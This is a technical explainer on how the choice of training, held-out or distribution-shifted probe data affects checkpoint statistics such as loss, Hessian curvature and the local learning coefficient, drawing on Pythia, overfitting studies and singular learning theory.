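# Training, held-out and out-of-distribution data as probes for training checkpoint statistics

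## Checkpoints, probe data and three statistics

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which reduces the network's error on a small batch of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that researchers save during training. The last checkpoint is enough to use the network, but researchers need earlier ones to find out when it acquired an ability and whether it did so gradually or abruptly.

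In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 language models for this purpose, with between 70 million and 12 billion weights and 154 checkpoints each. The models are transformers, networks that read a text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next token at every position. The checkpoints fall at initialization, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step to 143,000. A script rebuilds the exact contents of each training batch, so a researcher can match any checkpoint with the text the model had read by then. Using these records, Biderman and colleagues found that the models with 2.8 billion weights or more did better on tasks whose terms occurred often in the training data, but only after about step 65,000. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) follows circuits, the internal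 parts that carry out a given task, through all 154 Pythia checkpoints, and *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) traces phases of training through 19 checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-weight model.

Much of this work looks for stages, periods of training in which one kind of change dominates. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a transformer with about 3 million weights into five stages. Up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which. From then until step 6,500, it learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, in two stages, it built an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. The paper identifies no change in the fifth stage.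 It sets the boundaries where the curve of one statistic, the local learning coefficient, went flat, and only then examines what the model could do on either side. The first four stages reappeared in five runs with different random seeds.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers have matched such transitions to known events only after training and have not yet predicted one.

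### One set of weights, many possible numbers

A checkpoint statistic is a number computed from a saved set of weights and a set of data. The data is easy to overlook because papers often leave it out of the notation. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues write the loss as ℓ(w; q), a function of the weights w and a data distribution q, and drop the q only when it is the pretraining distribution. In software the data is an explicit argument. *DevInterp* (2024) is a code library from Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how structure develops during training. Its minimal example passes the sampling routine a model and a loader of training data, and a different loader would give a different number for the same model.

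The probe set is the data on which a researcher computes a checkpoint statistic. It comes in three kinds.

A training probe consists of examples the model has already trained on, so whether a text qualifies depends on the checkpoint. With Pythia, a researcher could rebuild the batch from step 50,000 and compute the loss on it using the checkpoint at step 60,000. At step 40,000, the model had not yet seen that batch. A curve computed on it across the whole run therefore measures the model on unseen text before step 50,000 and on training data afterward.

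A held-out probe comes from the same distribution as the training data, but the model never trains on it. Hoogland and colleagues computed their learning coefficients on a separate set of one million lines from the filtered text collection that supplied their training data. However, when Biderman and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the Pile, the public text collection on which they trained Pythia, it shrank from 334 billion tokens to about 207 billion, so a held-out passage may well have a close copy in the training data.

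A shifted probe comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) describes the Pile as a mixture of 22 sources, including Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on a subset of the Pile, then computed statistics on GitHub code alone. That probe is shifted because code was only part of the training mixture. Changing the proportions of the sources or adding text from outside the mixture also shifts the probe.

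### Loss and curvature

Let p(y | x, w) be the probability that a model with weights w gives to output y after input x. For a language model, x is the preceding text and y is the next token. On a probe set of n examples the empirical loss is

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w),

the average surprise at the correct answers. The population loss L(w) is the expected value of the same quantity over the whole distribution q. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, stress the difference between the two: L_n is a random variable that changes with the sample, while L depends only on the distribution. Nobody can compute L for natural text, so in practice an average over a large held-out probe stands in for it. A loss curve plots one of these averages against the training step.

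We can picture L as a surface, with the weights as horizontal position and the loss as height. Each data distribution has its own surface over the same weights. A checkpoint is one horizontal position, and it may lie at the bottom of a valley on one surface and halfway up a slope on another.

A toy case makes the point with numbers. Take a model with two weights that predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1, and suppose that y is in truth pure noise of variance 1. The best weights are then (0, 0). In distribution A, x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Distribution B is the same except that x₂ is always zero. The population losses are

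A: L(w) = 1.42 + ½(w₁² + w₂²)  
B: L(w) = 1.42 + ½w₁²

The loss at (0, 0) is 1.42 on both, but the surfaces around that point differ because w₂ does not affect the loss on B.

This difference appears in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how sharply the loss surface curves in each direction. Here its diagonal entries are (1, 1) under A and (1, 0) under B. For a network with 3 million weights, the full matrix has about nine trillion entries, so researchers usually report a summary such as the trace (the sum of the diagonal) or the largest eigenvalue (the greatest curvature in any direction).

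Researchers often use the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian. It is the average of ggᵀ over many draws, where g is the gradient of log p(y | x, w) with respect to the weights, x is an input from the probe set, and y is a label generated by the model itself. The probe set therefore supplies only the inputs. If the model's probabilities for y given x match the true ones, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the population loss, as it does in the toy case. Otherwise the two can differ.

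### The local learning coefficient

Curvature gives a poor account of a surface that is flat to second order. The functions w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a Hessian of zeros at the origin, yet the second leaves much more room for nearby weights of almost equal loss. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures that room. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it at a local minimum w* of the population loss. Take a small ball around w* in which no point has lower loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

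V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and the exponent λ is the LLC. When m is 1, λ is also the number of extra bits of information that it takes to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves.

In the toy case under distribution A, the low-loss weights fill a disc of radius √(2ε). Its area is 2πε, so λ = 1. Under B they fill a strip of half-width √(2ε), whose area within the ball grows as √ε, so λ = ½. Each direction with ordinary quadratic curvature adds ½ to λ, and unused directions add nothing. In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere. Such a model has no unused directions, so with d parameters its LLC is exactly d/2.

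Neural networks are not regular. The two functions above have LLCs of ½ and ¼, while a regular model with two weights would have an LLC of 1. A lower LLC means a more degenerate minimum, where the weights can change in more ways with almost no change in the loss. The LLC does not depend on the size of the curvature, so 100w² has the same LLC as w². Curvature statistics and the LLC can therefore move in opposite directions. In a second model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, a transformer trained to solve regression problems, the curvature began to fall around step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising. Three of the four stage boundaries visible in the LLC did not show up in the Hessian summaries.

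### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in millions of dimensions. The estimator of Lau and colleagues relies on a consequence of the volume law instead. Suppose one picks weights near w* at random and gives a point whose loss lies r above the minimum the relative weight exp(−nβr). Since V(r) grows as r^λ, the amount of volume at height r goes as r^(λ−1), and the average rise in loss is

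∫ r · r^(λ−1) · exp(−nβr) dr ÷ ∫ r^(λ−1) · exp(−nβr) dr = λ / (nβ).

Multiplying the average rise by nβ recovers λ. With a finite probe set the empirical loss replaces the population loss, which gives

λ̂(w*) = nβ [ E(L_n(w)) − L_n(w*) ].

E is the expectation over weights w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The second term in the exponent keeps w close to the checkpoint w*.

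Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces these weights. The sampler starts at w*. At each step it draws a minibatch of m examples from the probe set, computes the gradient of the minibatch loss L_m at the current weights, and changes the weights by

Δw = (η/2) [ −nβ ∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w) ] + Gaussian noise of variance η,

where η is the step size. The first term moves the weights downhill, the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise scatters them. The sampler logs the loss as it goes, and the average of these losses estimates E(L_n(w)). The probe set thus enters twice, once in the gradients that steer the sampler and again in the losses that go into the average. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 such chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint of their language model, with minibatches of 100, and spent about 200 GPU hours on the whole run. They reset the random seed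 each time, so that every checkpoint met the same examples and the same noise.

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss constrains the sampled weights. A high β confines them to regions of lowest loss, while a low β lets them reach regions of higher loss, so the estimate reflects the loss surface at a coarser scale. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n, at which finite-sample noise does not bias the estimate as n grows. Hoogland and colleagues found that this made sampling impractical for large n, so they used the minibatch size of 100 in place of n, which gave nβ = 100/log 100, or about 22. With β = 1/log n, a probe set of a million examples would give nβ of about 72,000.

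The localization strength γ sets how strongly the sampler is pulled towards the checkpoint. If γ is too small, the sampler may move to a different region with lower loss, and if it is too large, the pull outweighs the effect of the loss. On a quadratic surface, a direction with curvature h adds ½ · nβh / (nβh + γ) to the estimate instead of the full ½. The table applies this formula to the toy case with nβ = 22 and two values of γ. The larger value is the one Hoogland and colleagues report for their two-layer language model.

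| Statistic at w* = (0, 0) | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Population loss | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 1 |
| True LLC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Estimated LLC, γ = 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Estimated LLC, γ = 100 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Under strong localization, the estimates fall far below the true values but keep their order. Wang and colleagues similarly say they have reason to trust the ranking of their estimates for transformers, whose true LLCs are unknown, but they do not vouch for the values. Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear step between them, provide better evidence because mathematicians have derived their exact LLCs. Lau and colleagues' estimates matched the theory in such networks with up to 100 million parameters. Even so, Timaeus describes LLC estimation in its documentation as "more of an art than a science".

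Published estimates also use different kinds of probe data. Lau and colleagues' general formula uses the training sample, so the same data serves both to find the weights and to measure the loss surface around them. This did no visible harm in the linear networks. For their language model they sampled on a validation set instead. Wang and colleagues' data-refined LLC replaces the training distribution with any other of the researcher's choice, such as code. Each choice gives a different loss surface for the same weights, and the definition of the LLC holds only at a minimum of the surface in use. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that checkpoints from the middle of training are typically not minima of the population loss, and Lau and colleagues warn that the estimate can be negative at such points. The meaning of any checkpoint statistic therefore depends on which distribution's loss surface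 it describes and whether the checkpoint is at a minimum of that surface.

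## Loss curves on seen, held-out and shifted text

The loss is the easiest of the three statistics to compute, and training software records it at every step with no extra computation. The recorded value is the average loss on the current batch, just before the weight update on that batch. It estimates the population loss only if the model has not trained on that batch before.

### A fresh batch before and after its update

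Suppose training makes a single pass over independent examples from a distribution q, in an order that does not depend on their content. Write w_t for the weights at step t and B for the batch that comes next. The weights depend on the random starting point and on the earlier batches, but not on B. For a model with these weights, B is an ordinary random sample from q, so

E[ L_B(w_t) | w_t ] = L(w_t),

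where L_B is the average loss on the batch. The recorded loss is therefore an unbiased estimate: it misses in both directions from step to step, and the misses average out to zero. *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) puts the condition in terms of sampling. One pass in an order chosen independently of the data has the same distribution as drawing new observations from the population. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) accordingly treats a fresh batch as a small held-out set. The gradient on a fresh batch is unbiased too, and *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) concludes that a learner on non-repeating data performs gradient descent on its generalization error.

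The update ends this. Let g be the gradient of the batch loss, and let plain gradient descent change the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. For small η the batch loss falls by about η‖g‖², while the population loss falls by about η g·∇L. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses the same expansion to explain why the gap between training and test loss grows. Since g equals ∇L plus sampling noise, the averages over possible batches are

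E‖g‖² = ‖∇L‖² + S/b and E[g·∇L] = ‖∇L‖²,

where b is the number of examples in the batch and S is the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all weights. On average, then, one update lowers the loss on its own batch by ηS/b more than it lowers the population loss.

In a one-weight version of the earlier toy case, the model predicts y as w, y is pure noise of variance 1, and the population loss is 1.42 + ½w². Training starts at the best weight, w = 0, with batches of 10 examples and η = 0.1. Before the update, the expected batch loss equals the population loss, 1.42. The update moves w to a tenth of the batch's average y. On average, this lowers the loss on that batch by 0.0095 and raises the population loss by 0.0005. The gap between the two losses is then 0.01, which is ηS/b.

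Anyone who recomputes losses from saved weights in a single-pass run can use later batches as a held-out probe for a checkpoint, but the batch used in the update that produced the checkpoint is already a training probe. Smoothing the recorded loss introduces a separate error. An average over the last few hundred steps includes losses from older weights, so it is too high for the current checkpoint while the loss is falling.

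From the second epoch (full pass over the training set) on, the recorded training loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the population loss, because the weights already depend on the batch. It follows the empirical loss on a finite set instead. If the ten examples in the toy case were the entire training set, repeated passes would move w to their average, and the expected training loss would fall to 1.37 while the population loss rose to 1.47. With 1,000 examples the gap would be 0.001 instead of 0.1. A held-out probe stays unbiased over any number of epochs because no update depends on it. It becomes slightly optimistic only if the researcher uses it to pick the best of many checkpoints and then reports that checkpoint's loss on the same text.

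### Why a fixed probe set is less noisy

Unbiased estimates can still be too noisy to compare. Let the loss on a single document have variance σ² at each of two checkpoints, and let ρ be the correlation between the two losses on the same document. If the researcher uses N documents for one checkpoint and N different ones for the other, the variance of the measured difference is 2σ²/N. If both checkpoints get the same N documents, the variance of the difference on one document is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², so the variance of the average is

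2σ²(1 − ρ)/N.

When two checkpoints are evaluated on the same documents, a document that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when their losses are subtracted. If the losses have a correlation of ρ = 0.95, the variance of the difference is twenty times smaller than with separate documents. Suppose the standard deviation of loss across documents is 0.5 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) and each checkpoint is evaluated on N = 10,000 documents. The standard error of the difference is then 0.0071 with separate documents and 0.0016 with shared ones. A true improvement of 0.005 nats would be smaller than one standard error with separate documents, but about three standard errors with shared ones.

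The loss that training software records has the larger variance because each step uses a different batch and N is small. But a fixed probe set makes only the differences in loss between checkpoints precise. Each loss still has a standard error of 0.005 in this example, and neighbouring checkpoints share most of that error, so a smooth curve may lie entirely above or below the population loss. The gain in precision also shrinks for checkpoints far apart in training, where ρ is likely to be lower.

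A more precise estimate of the loss level requires more evaluation text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) evaluated every model on the same 100 million held-out tokens to reduce noise, whereas *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) used 4 million. Min also repeated several runs on three separately sampled training sets. The standard deviation of the held-out loss across the three was between 0.0002 and 0.0032, far less than the differences the paper reports between training recipes.

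### How far seen and unseen text part

In an early controlled comparison on image classification, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020, *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*) trained two copies of each network for the same number of steps, one passing 100 times over 50,000 images and the other passing once over 5 million. Real datasets of this kind were too small, so they generated 6 million synthetic images in the style of a standard benchmark. They stopped both copies when the one trained on repeated data reached 1% training error. Across 500 random architectures, the two copies often ended within 3% of each other in soft error (one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label) on test images.

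In the same experiments, test loss diverged drastically between the copies, even where soft error stayed close. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that training to convergence on repeated data makes the weights grow and the predicted probabilities concentrate on one label. Soft error on an example cannot exceed 1, but loss has no upper limit, so a confident wrong answer raises the loss much more.

In language models that read their data about once, seen and unseen text are hard to tell apart. Most of the evidence comes from studies of membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a test by Duan and colleagues on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, in which methods based on the loss and related quantities separated the Pile's training text from its test text barely better than chance. *Estimating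 Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) reports that the losses on training and other text had nearly identical distributions in five sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2.

The gap after one pass is still not zero. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) applied a stronger method, which calibrates each text's loss against other models. The paper measured success as the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A model with 44 million weights reached 0.620 after one epoch on the full dataset. The same architecture trained on half the data reached 0.628 after one epoch and 0.744 after two. Both runs had the same total amount of training, so repetition accounts for the difference between 0.620 and 0.744. A model with 140 million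 weights went from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten epochs.

With more repetition, the gap appears in the average loss. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) studies models of 14, 31 and 59 million weights trained repeatedly on a billion tokens of web text. The loss on unseen text minus the loss on seen text grew with the number of repetitions, and grew faster in the larger models. This difference began to change before the held-out loss started to rise, so tracking both losses gives an earlier sign of overfitting than tracking the held-out loss alone.

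Part of the loss gap between seen and unseen text can come from the texts themselves. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares clean held-out text with held-out text that overlaps heavily with the training pool. For a 50-million-weight model, the overlapping text had a loss 0.129 nats lower after one repetition and 0.579 nats lower after 48. Its loss was also 0.074 nats lower for a control model that never trained on the pool, so that much of the gap reflects easier text. A study needs such a control to separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the text.

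Data-limited runs show how much held-out loss can worsen. Min trained models on a billion tokens of filtered web text, tuning the learning rate and the number of epochs for each batch size. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained to epoch 32 on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text.

| Run | Weights | Unique tokens | Epoch of lowest held-out loss | Lowest held-out loss (nats) |
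|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min, batch of 512 | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | 8 | 3.124 |
| Min, batch of 64 | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | 20 | 2.977 |
| Min, batch of 64 | 153 million | 1 billion | 112 | 3.332 |
| *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement* | 336 million | 7.4 million | about 5 | 4.89 |
| *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement* | 134 million | 7.4 million | about 5 | 4.97 |

By epoch 32, the held-out losses of the two Korean models had risen to 7.61 and 7.80. For the smaller model, this means the typical probability of the correct token fell about seventeenfold. These figures come from one random seed. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the held-out loss similarly reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 of 100, then rose without interruption to well above its level after one epoch.

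In Min's runs, ranking recipes by training loss gave the wrong order. Late in training, the 1.5-billion-weight model had a lower training loss but a higher held-out loss with batches of 512 than with batches of 64. Batches of 16 also gave a lower training loss and a higher held-out loss than batches of 64. Min's best run at that batch size did about as well on held-out text as a single pass over eight times as much unique text, although it had processed twenty times as much. Reused text was therefore worth less than fresh text, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found that reused and fresh images gave nearly equal soft error.

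The point at which the curves diverge depends on the training recipe as well as the number of epochs. Min found that with batches of 512, cutting the documents into new sequences at every epoch moved the best checkpoint from epoch 8 to epoch 24 and lowered the held-out loss from 3.124 to 3.064. A probe made of familiar documents in new sequences therefore falls between a repeated batch and unseen text. Kim and colleagues needed up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, to prevent overfitting when they trained on 200 million tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, model the effect of repetition as a penalty added to the loss, and find that strong weight decay cuts the penalty's coefficient by about 70%.

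A rise in held-out loss might still reflect only overconfidence, as in the image classifiers, but *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) provides some evidence that language models also become less accurate. It continued training a language model on a limited set of mathematical text for up to 180 epochs, and the model's accuracy on mathematics declined once the held-out loss began to rise.

### What an equal held-out loss leaves open

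A held-out probe measures a model on one distribution, and two models can have the same held-out loss but behave differently outside that distribution. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Position* for what they call the saturation regime, where a model has reached the lowest possible test loss. Even models with this loss can differ, because a context that never occurs in the distribution contributes nothing to the average, however the model continues it.

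To demonstrate this, they trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. They then gave it prompts in which an a comes after a b, which no training string contains. The completed strings had equal numbers of both letters in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds. They also trained two more models with an extra loss term, one on data that taught the equal-count rule for such prompts and the other on data that taught against it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success rates on these prompts differed widely.

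In natural text most contexts are rare rather than impossible, so Reizinger and colleagues prove a weaker version for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from a distribution that has this ability and swap the two most probable answers after a few long prompts of the right form. The altered distribution no longer has the ability, but as the prompts get longer, their probability goes to zero, and so does the effect of the swap on the loss. Changes in rare contexts might also have little effect on a real loss curve. If one token in 10,000 belongs to some kind of context, and the loss on those tokens rises by 2 nats, the average rises by 0.0002, which is no more than the smallest variation Min saw between training sets.

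The proof shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on natural text or how near a model is to it. Runs in which researchers plotted both curves for the same model are better evidence of what ordinary training produces.

### Shifted curves that turn while the training loss falls

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a 12-layer transformer to label images of handwritten characters. Each input held eight labelled images and one unlabelled image, and three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled one. The model could either copy the label from those three or memorize it, since each of the 1,600 characters kept its label throughout training. To tell the two strategies apart, they built a shifted probe in which every sequence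 assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters at random, so the model could beat 50% accuracy only by copying from the context.

Accuracy on this probe rose well above chance and later fell back, while the training loss kept decreasing. Earlier researchers had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so they did not see the decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. They found the same rise and fall across model sizes and datasets, though strong regularization appeared to prevent the fall.

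Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found the pattern in a setting where the two competing solutions have known formulas. Each sequence contains 16 input–output pairs from a hidden linear rule, and training draws the rule from a fixed list of M. One solution is ridge regression, which fits a rule to the pairs in the context and works for any rule. The other weights the M rules by how well each fits the context. It has the lowest possible error on the training distribution but does worse on rules outside the list.

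Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights at many values of M and tested each checkpoint on new rules. For M from 16 to 128, the error on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the list-based solution. For M of 362 or more, the transformers approached ridge regression and stayed there. The list-based solution has the lower error on the training rules, so a held-out probe of new sequences from the same list would show the switch to it as a further improvement.

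They explain the order of events with the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ. The Bayesian theory behind it favors the solution with the lowest value of about nℓ + λ log n, where ℓ is the loss and n is the number of examples. If the list-based solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 20, the theory favors the simpler solution until n reaches about 20,000. Their LLC estimates for the list-based solution rise with M and pass that of ridge regression around the value of M where the rise and fall begins. However, gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and under the theory every model should eventually leave ridge regression, which those with large M never did.

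Other tasks give similar curves. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) uses sequences from random Markov chains and finds that error on new chains rose while error on familiar ones slowly fell. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) extends the finding to settings where the model never forms an induction circuit, so losing that circuit cannot be the general cause of the rise.

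These tasks are all synthetic, but *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports a comparable split on real biological data. It tracks pretraining loss on held-out cells from the training collection and on untreated cells from a separate benchmark. The held-out loss fell smoothly throughout the run. The benchmark loss dropped sharply early on, then rose for the rest of the run at every model size and data size. Selecting by held-out loss would therefore pick the final checkpoint, which is far from the best for the benchmark cells. Without an accuracy measure, however, the rise could reflect a lost ability or, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' classifiers, growing confidence in wrong predictions.

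A narrower probe can also reveal a stage of learning where the average loss shows only steady progress. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the losses of a million individual tokens, each in its own context, throughout a pretraining run. Each token's loss tended to fall in a single localized drop, and the drops came at widely different times, so the average loss falls smoothly. A probe restricted to tokens whose losses drop at about the same time would show a distinct step where the full held-out curve has no visible feature.

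## What singular learning theory assumes about the data

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate minima. The theory's theorems link the coefficient to the quality of a model's predictions, but only when the data meet certain conditions. Those conditions also determine when training, held-out and shifted probes have the same coefficient.

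### Independent examples and one best prediction

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) assumes that the data are n examples drawn independently from a single distribution q. The model is a family of distributions p(x | w) whose d weights lie in a bounded region, and d stays fixed as n grows. A prior φ(w) gives every setting of the weights a starting plausibility. At least one setting w* must minimize the population loss L(w). Many settings may reach that minimum, as is usual in neural networks, but they must all make the same predictions.

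Since q defines L, it also defines w* and the excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w*), neither of which depends on the sample. For a model that predicts outputs y from inputs x, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) takes the input distribution as given, so the weights describe only the distribution of y given x.

A distribution q is realizable if some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly. It is regular for the model if w* is unique and the Hessian there is positive definite, and singular otherwise. The theory also needs a condition on f, the log of p(x | w*)/p(x | w), whose average over q is K(w). Near the minimum, the average of f must be at least some fixed positive multiple of the average of f², which keeps the sampling noise in the empirical loss small wherever the excess loss is small. This condition holds whenever q is realizable or regular.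 For a transformer, natural text is very likely neither realizable nor regular, so the condition may or may not hold.

These statements concern the best weights in the whole region, but a checkpoint is a single point in it. Watanabe's 2024 review handles the local case by splitting the prior into pieces, one for each neighbourhood. Each piece has its own best weights w_k and coefficient λ_k, which is the LLC at w_k if the prior is positive there. A prior that is zero at the degenerate points can raise the coefficient.

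### The free energy and the two error formulas

Bayesian inference keeps all the weights instead of choosing one setting. It weights each w by φ(w) · exp(−nL_n(w)), which gives the posterior, and it predicts with the average of p(x | w) over the posterior. The free energy is

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) dw.

It equals the total loss of a learner that predicts each example using only the examples before it.

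The volume law from the definition of the LLC gives the size of F_n. Take exp(−nL_n(w*)) out of the integral and replace the remaining empirical excess loss by K(w). The volume of weights at excess loss r grows as r^(λ−1), and

∫ r^(λ−1) exp(−nr) dr = Γ(λ) · n^(−λ),

where Γ(λ) is a constant. Taking minus the logarithm gives nL_n(w*) + λ log n plus a constant. Watanabe's theorem, which also handles the noise that this sketch ignores, is

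F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n,

where m is the multiplicity and R_n is a random term that stays bounded in size as n grows. With a million examples, λ = 1 and m = 2, the λ log n term is 13.8 nats and the correction takes off 2.6.

The loss on the next example is F_{n+1} − F_n. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) uses this to sketch the theory's best-known result, that the expected population loss of the Bayesian prediction exceeds L(w*) by about λ/n. This is because the λ log n term grows by λ log((n+1)/n), or about λ/n, with each new example. A lower λ therefore means better prediction from the same number of examples. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) also gives the next term, −(m − 1)/(n log n).

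The loss on the training sample needs a second constant. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proves that, at inverse temperature β, the expected excess losses approach

population: [ (λ − ν)/β + ν ] / n  
training: [ (λ − ν)/β − ν ] / n

The population excess is measured relative to L(w*) and the training excess relative to L_n(w*). The constant ν, called the singular fluctuation, is β/2 times the expected sum, over the training examples, of the posterior variance of log p(X_i | w). At β = 1, which is ordinary Bayesian inference, the formulas reduce to λ/n for the population excess and (λ − 2ν)/n for the training excess.

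The one-weight model of the previous section is regular and realizable, so Watanabe's results give λ = ν = d/2 = ½. With ten examples, the excess is +0.05 on the population and −0.05 on the training sample, which makes the expected losses 1.47 and 1.37. Repeated passes over the ten examples produced the same values.

In singular models λ and ν differ, and ν is harder to find. Mathematicians had worked out λ for several kinds of network before *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (2011) gave the first exact values of ν for any singular case. For data that are both singular and unrealizable, Watanabe (2010) describes λ and ν as unknown constants.

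The gap between the two losses at β = 1 is 2ν/n, so it measures ν and gives no direct information about λ. Since ν depends on how much the posterior predictions vary on individual training examples, a researcher who can sample the posterior can estimate the gap from the training data alone. The widely applicable information criterion, named in the 2010 paper's title, estimates the population loss by adding this estimated gap to the training loss.

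### One coefficient for every sample from q

λ depends on the volume of weights with small K, and K is an average over q, so λ does not depend on which examples are sampled. If a researcher draws a million examples from q and trains on half of them, λ is the same for both halves, though the two halves can give different estimates of it.

Suppose that w* is known and the researcher applies the LLC estimator there, using n examples drawn from q independently of w*. In the one-weight model, with no localization, the expected estimate is

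λ̂ = ½ − β/2.

The estimate falls short by β/2 because of sampling noise. For a general model at fixed β, Watanabe's formulas give a shortfall of βν instead. The estimate is zero on average at β = 1. At the recommended β = 1/log n, it is 0.464 for a million examples and approaches ½ as n grows. The calculation is the same whether the examples come from a held-out file or from a part of the training file that the model has not yet read, so a large fresh training sample and a held-out sample estimate the same λ with the same error.

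Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out each training example in turn and predicts it from a posterior fitted to the others. Watanabe proved in 2010 that, at β = 1, the excess loss measured this way and the true population excess loss add up to 2λ/n, apart from smaller terms. Both losses vary with the training sample, but their sum is nearly constant, so samples that give a lower cross-validation excess tend to give a higher population excess.

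### Shifts that leave the coefficient unchanged

A shifted probe replaces q with another distribution q′ and K with another excess loss K′. The two can still have the same coefficient. Suppose that the shift is a covariate shift, so the inputs have a new distribution but the outputs given the inputs do not. Suppose also that q is realizable, with w* reproducing the outputs exactly for every input. Let D(x, w) be the extra loss at input x from using w instead of w*. Then

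K(w) = ∫ q(x) D(x, w) dx and K′(w) = ∫ q′(x) D(x, w) dx.

Realizability makes D(x, w) zero or positive for every x, because no prediction can beat the true one on average. If the density ratio q′(x)/q(x) always lies between two positive constants a and b, then

a·K(w) ≤ K′(w) ≤ b·K(w).

Let V(ε) and V′(ε) be the volumes of weights near w* where K and K′ are below ε. The two inequalities give V(ε/b) ≤ V′(ε) ≤ V(ε/a). Dividing ε by a constant multiplies ε^λ by another constant without changing the exponent, so λ′ = λ. The multiplicity does not change either.

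Suppose 10% of the inputs in q are code and 90% are prose, and a probe has equal parts of each. The density ratio is 5 for code and 0.56 for prose, so K′ is between 0.56K and 5K, and the coefficient stays the same. This argument applies only if each input can be identified as code or prose. If some text could come from either source, changing the proportions also changes the probabilities of its continuations, so the shift is no longer a covariate shift.

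A code-only probe has a density ratio of 10 on code and 0 on prose relative to the training data, so the ratio is still bounded above but no longer has a positive lower bound. Watanabe lists the rule that if one excess loss is at most a constant times another, its learning coefficient λ is no larger. In the realizable case, restricting the probe to one source can therefore lower λ at w* but never raise it. Adding a new kind of input to the mixture can raise λ but never lower it, provided that w* also predicts the new inputs exactly.

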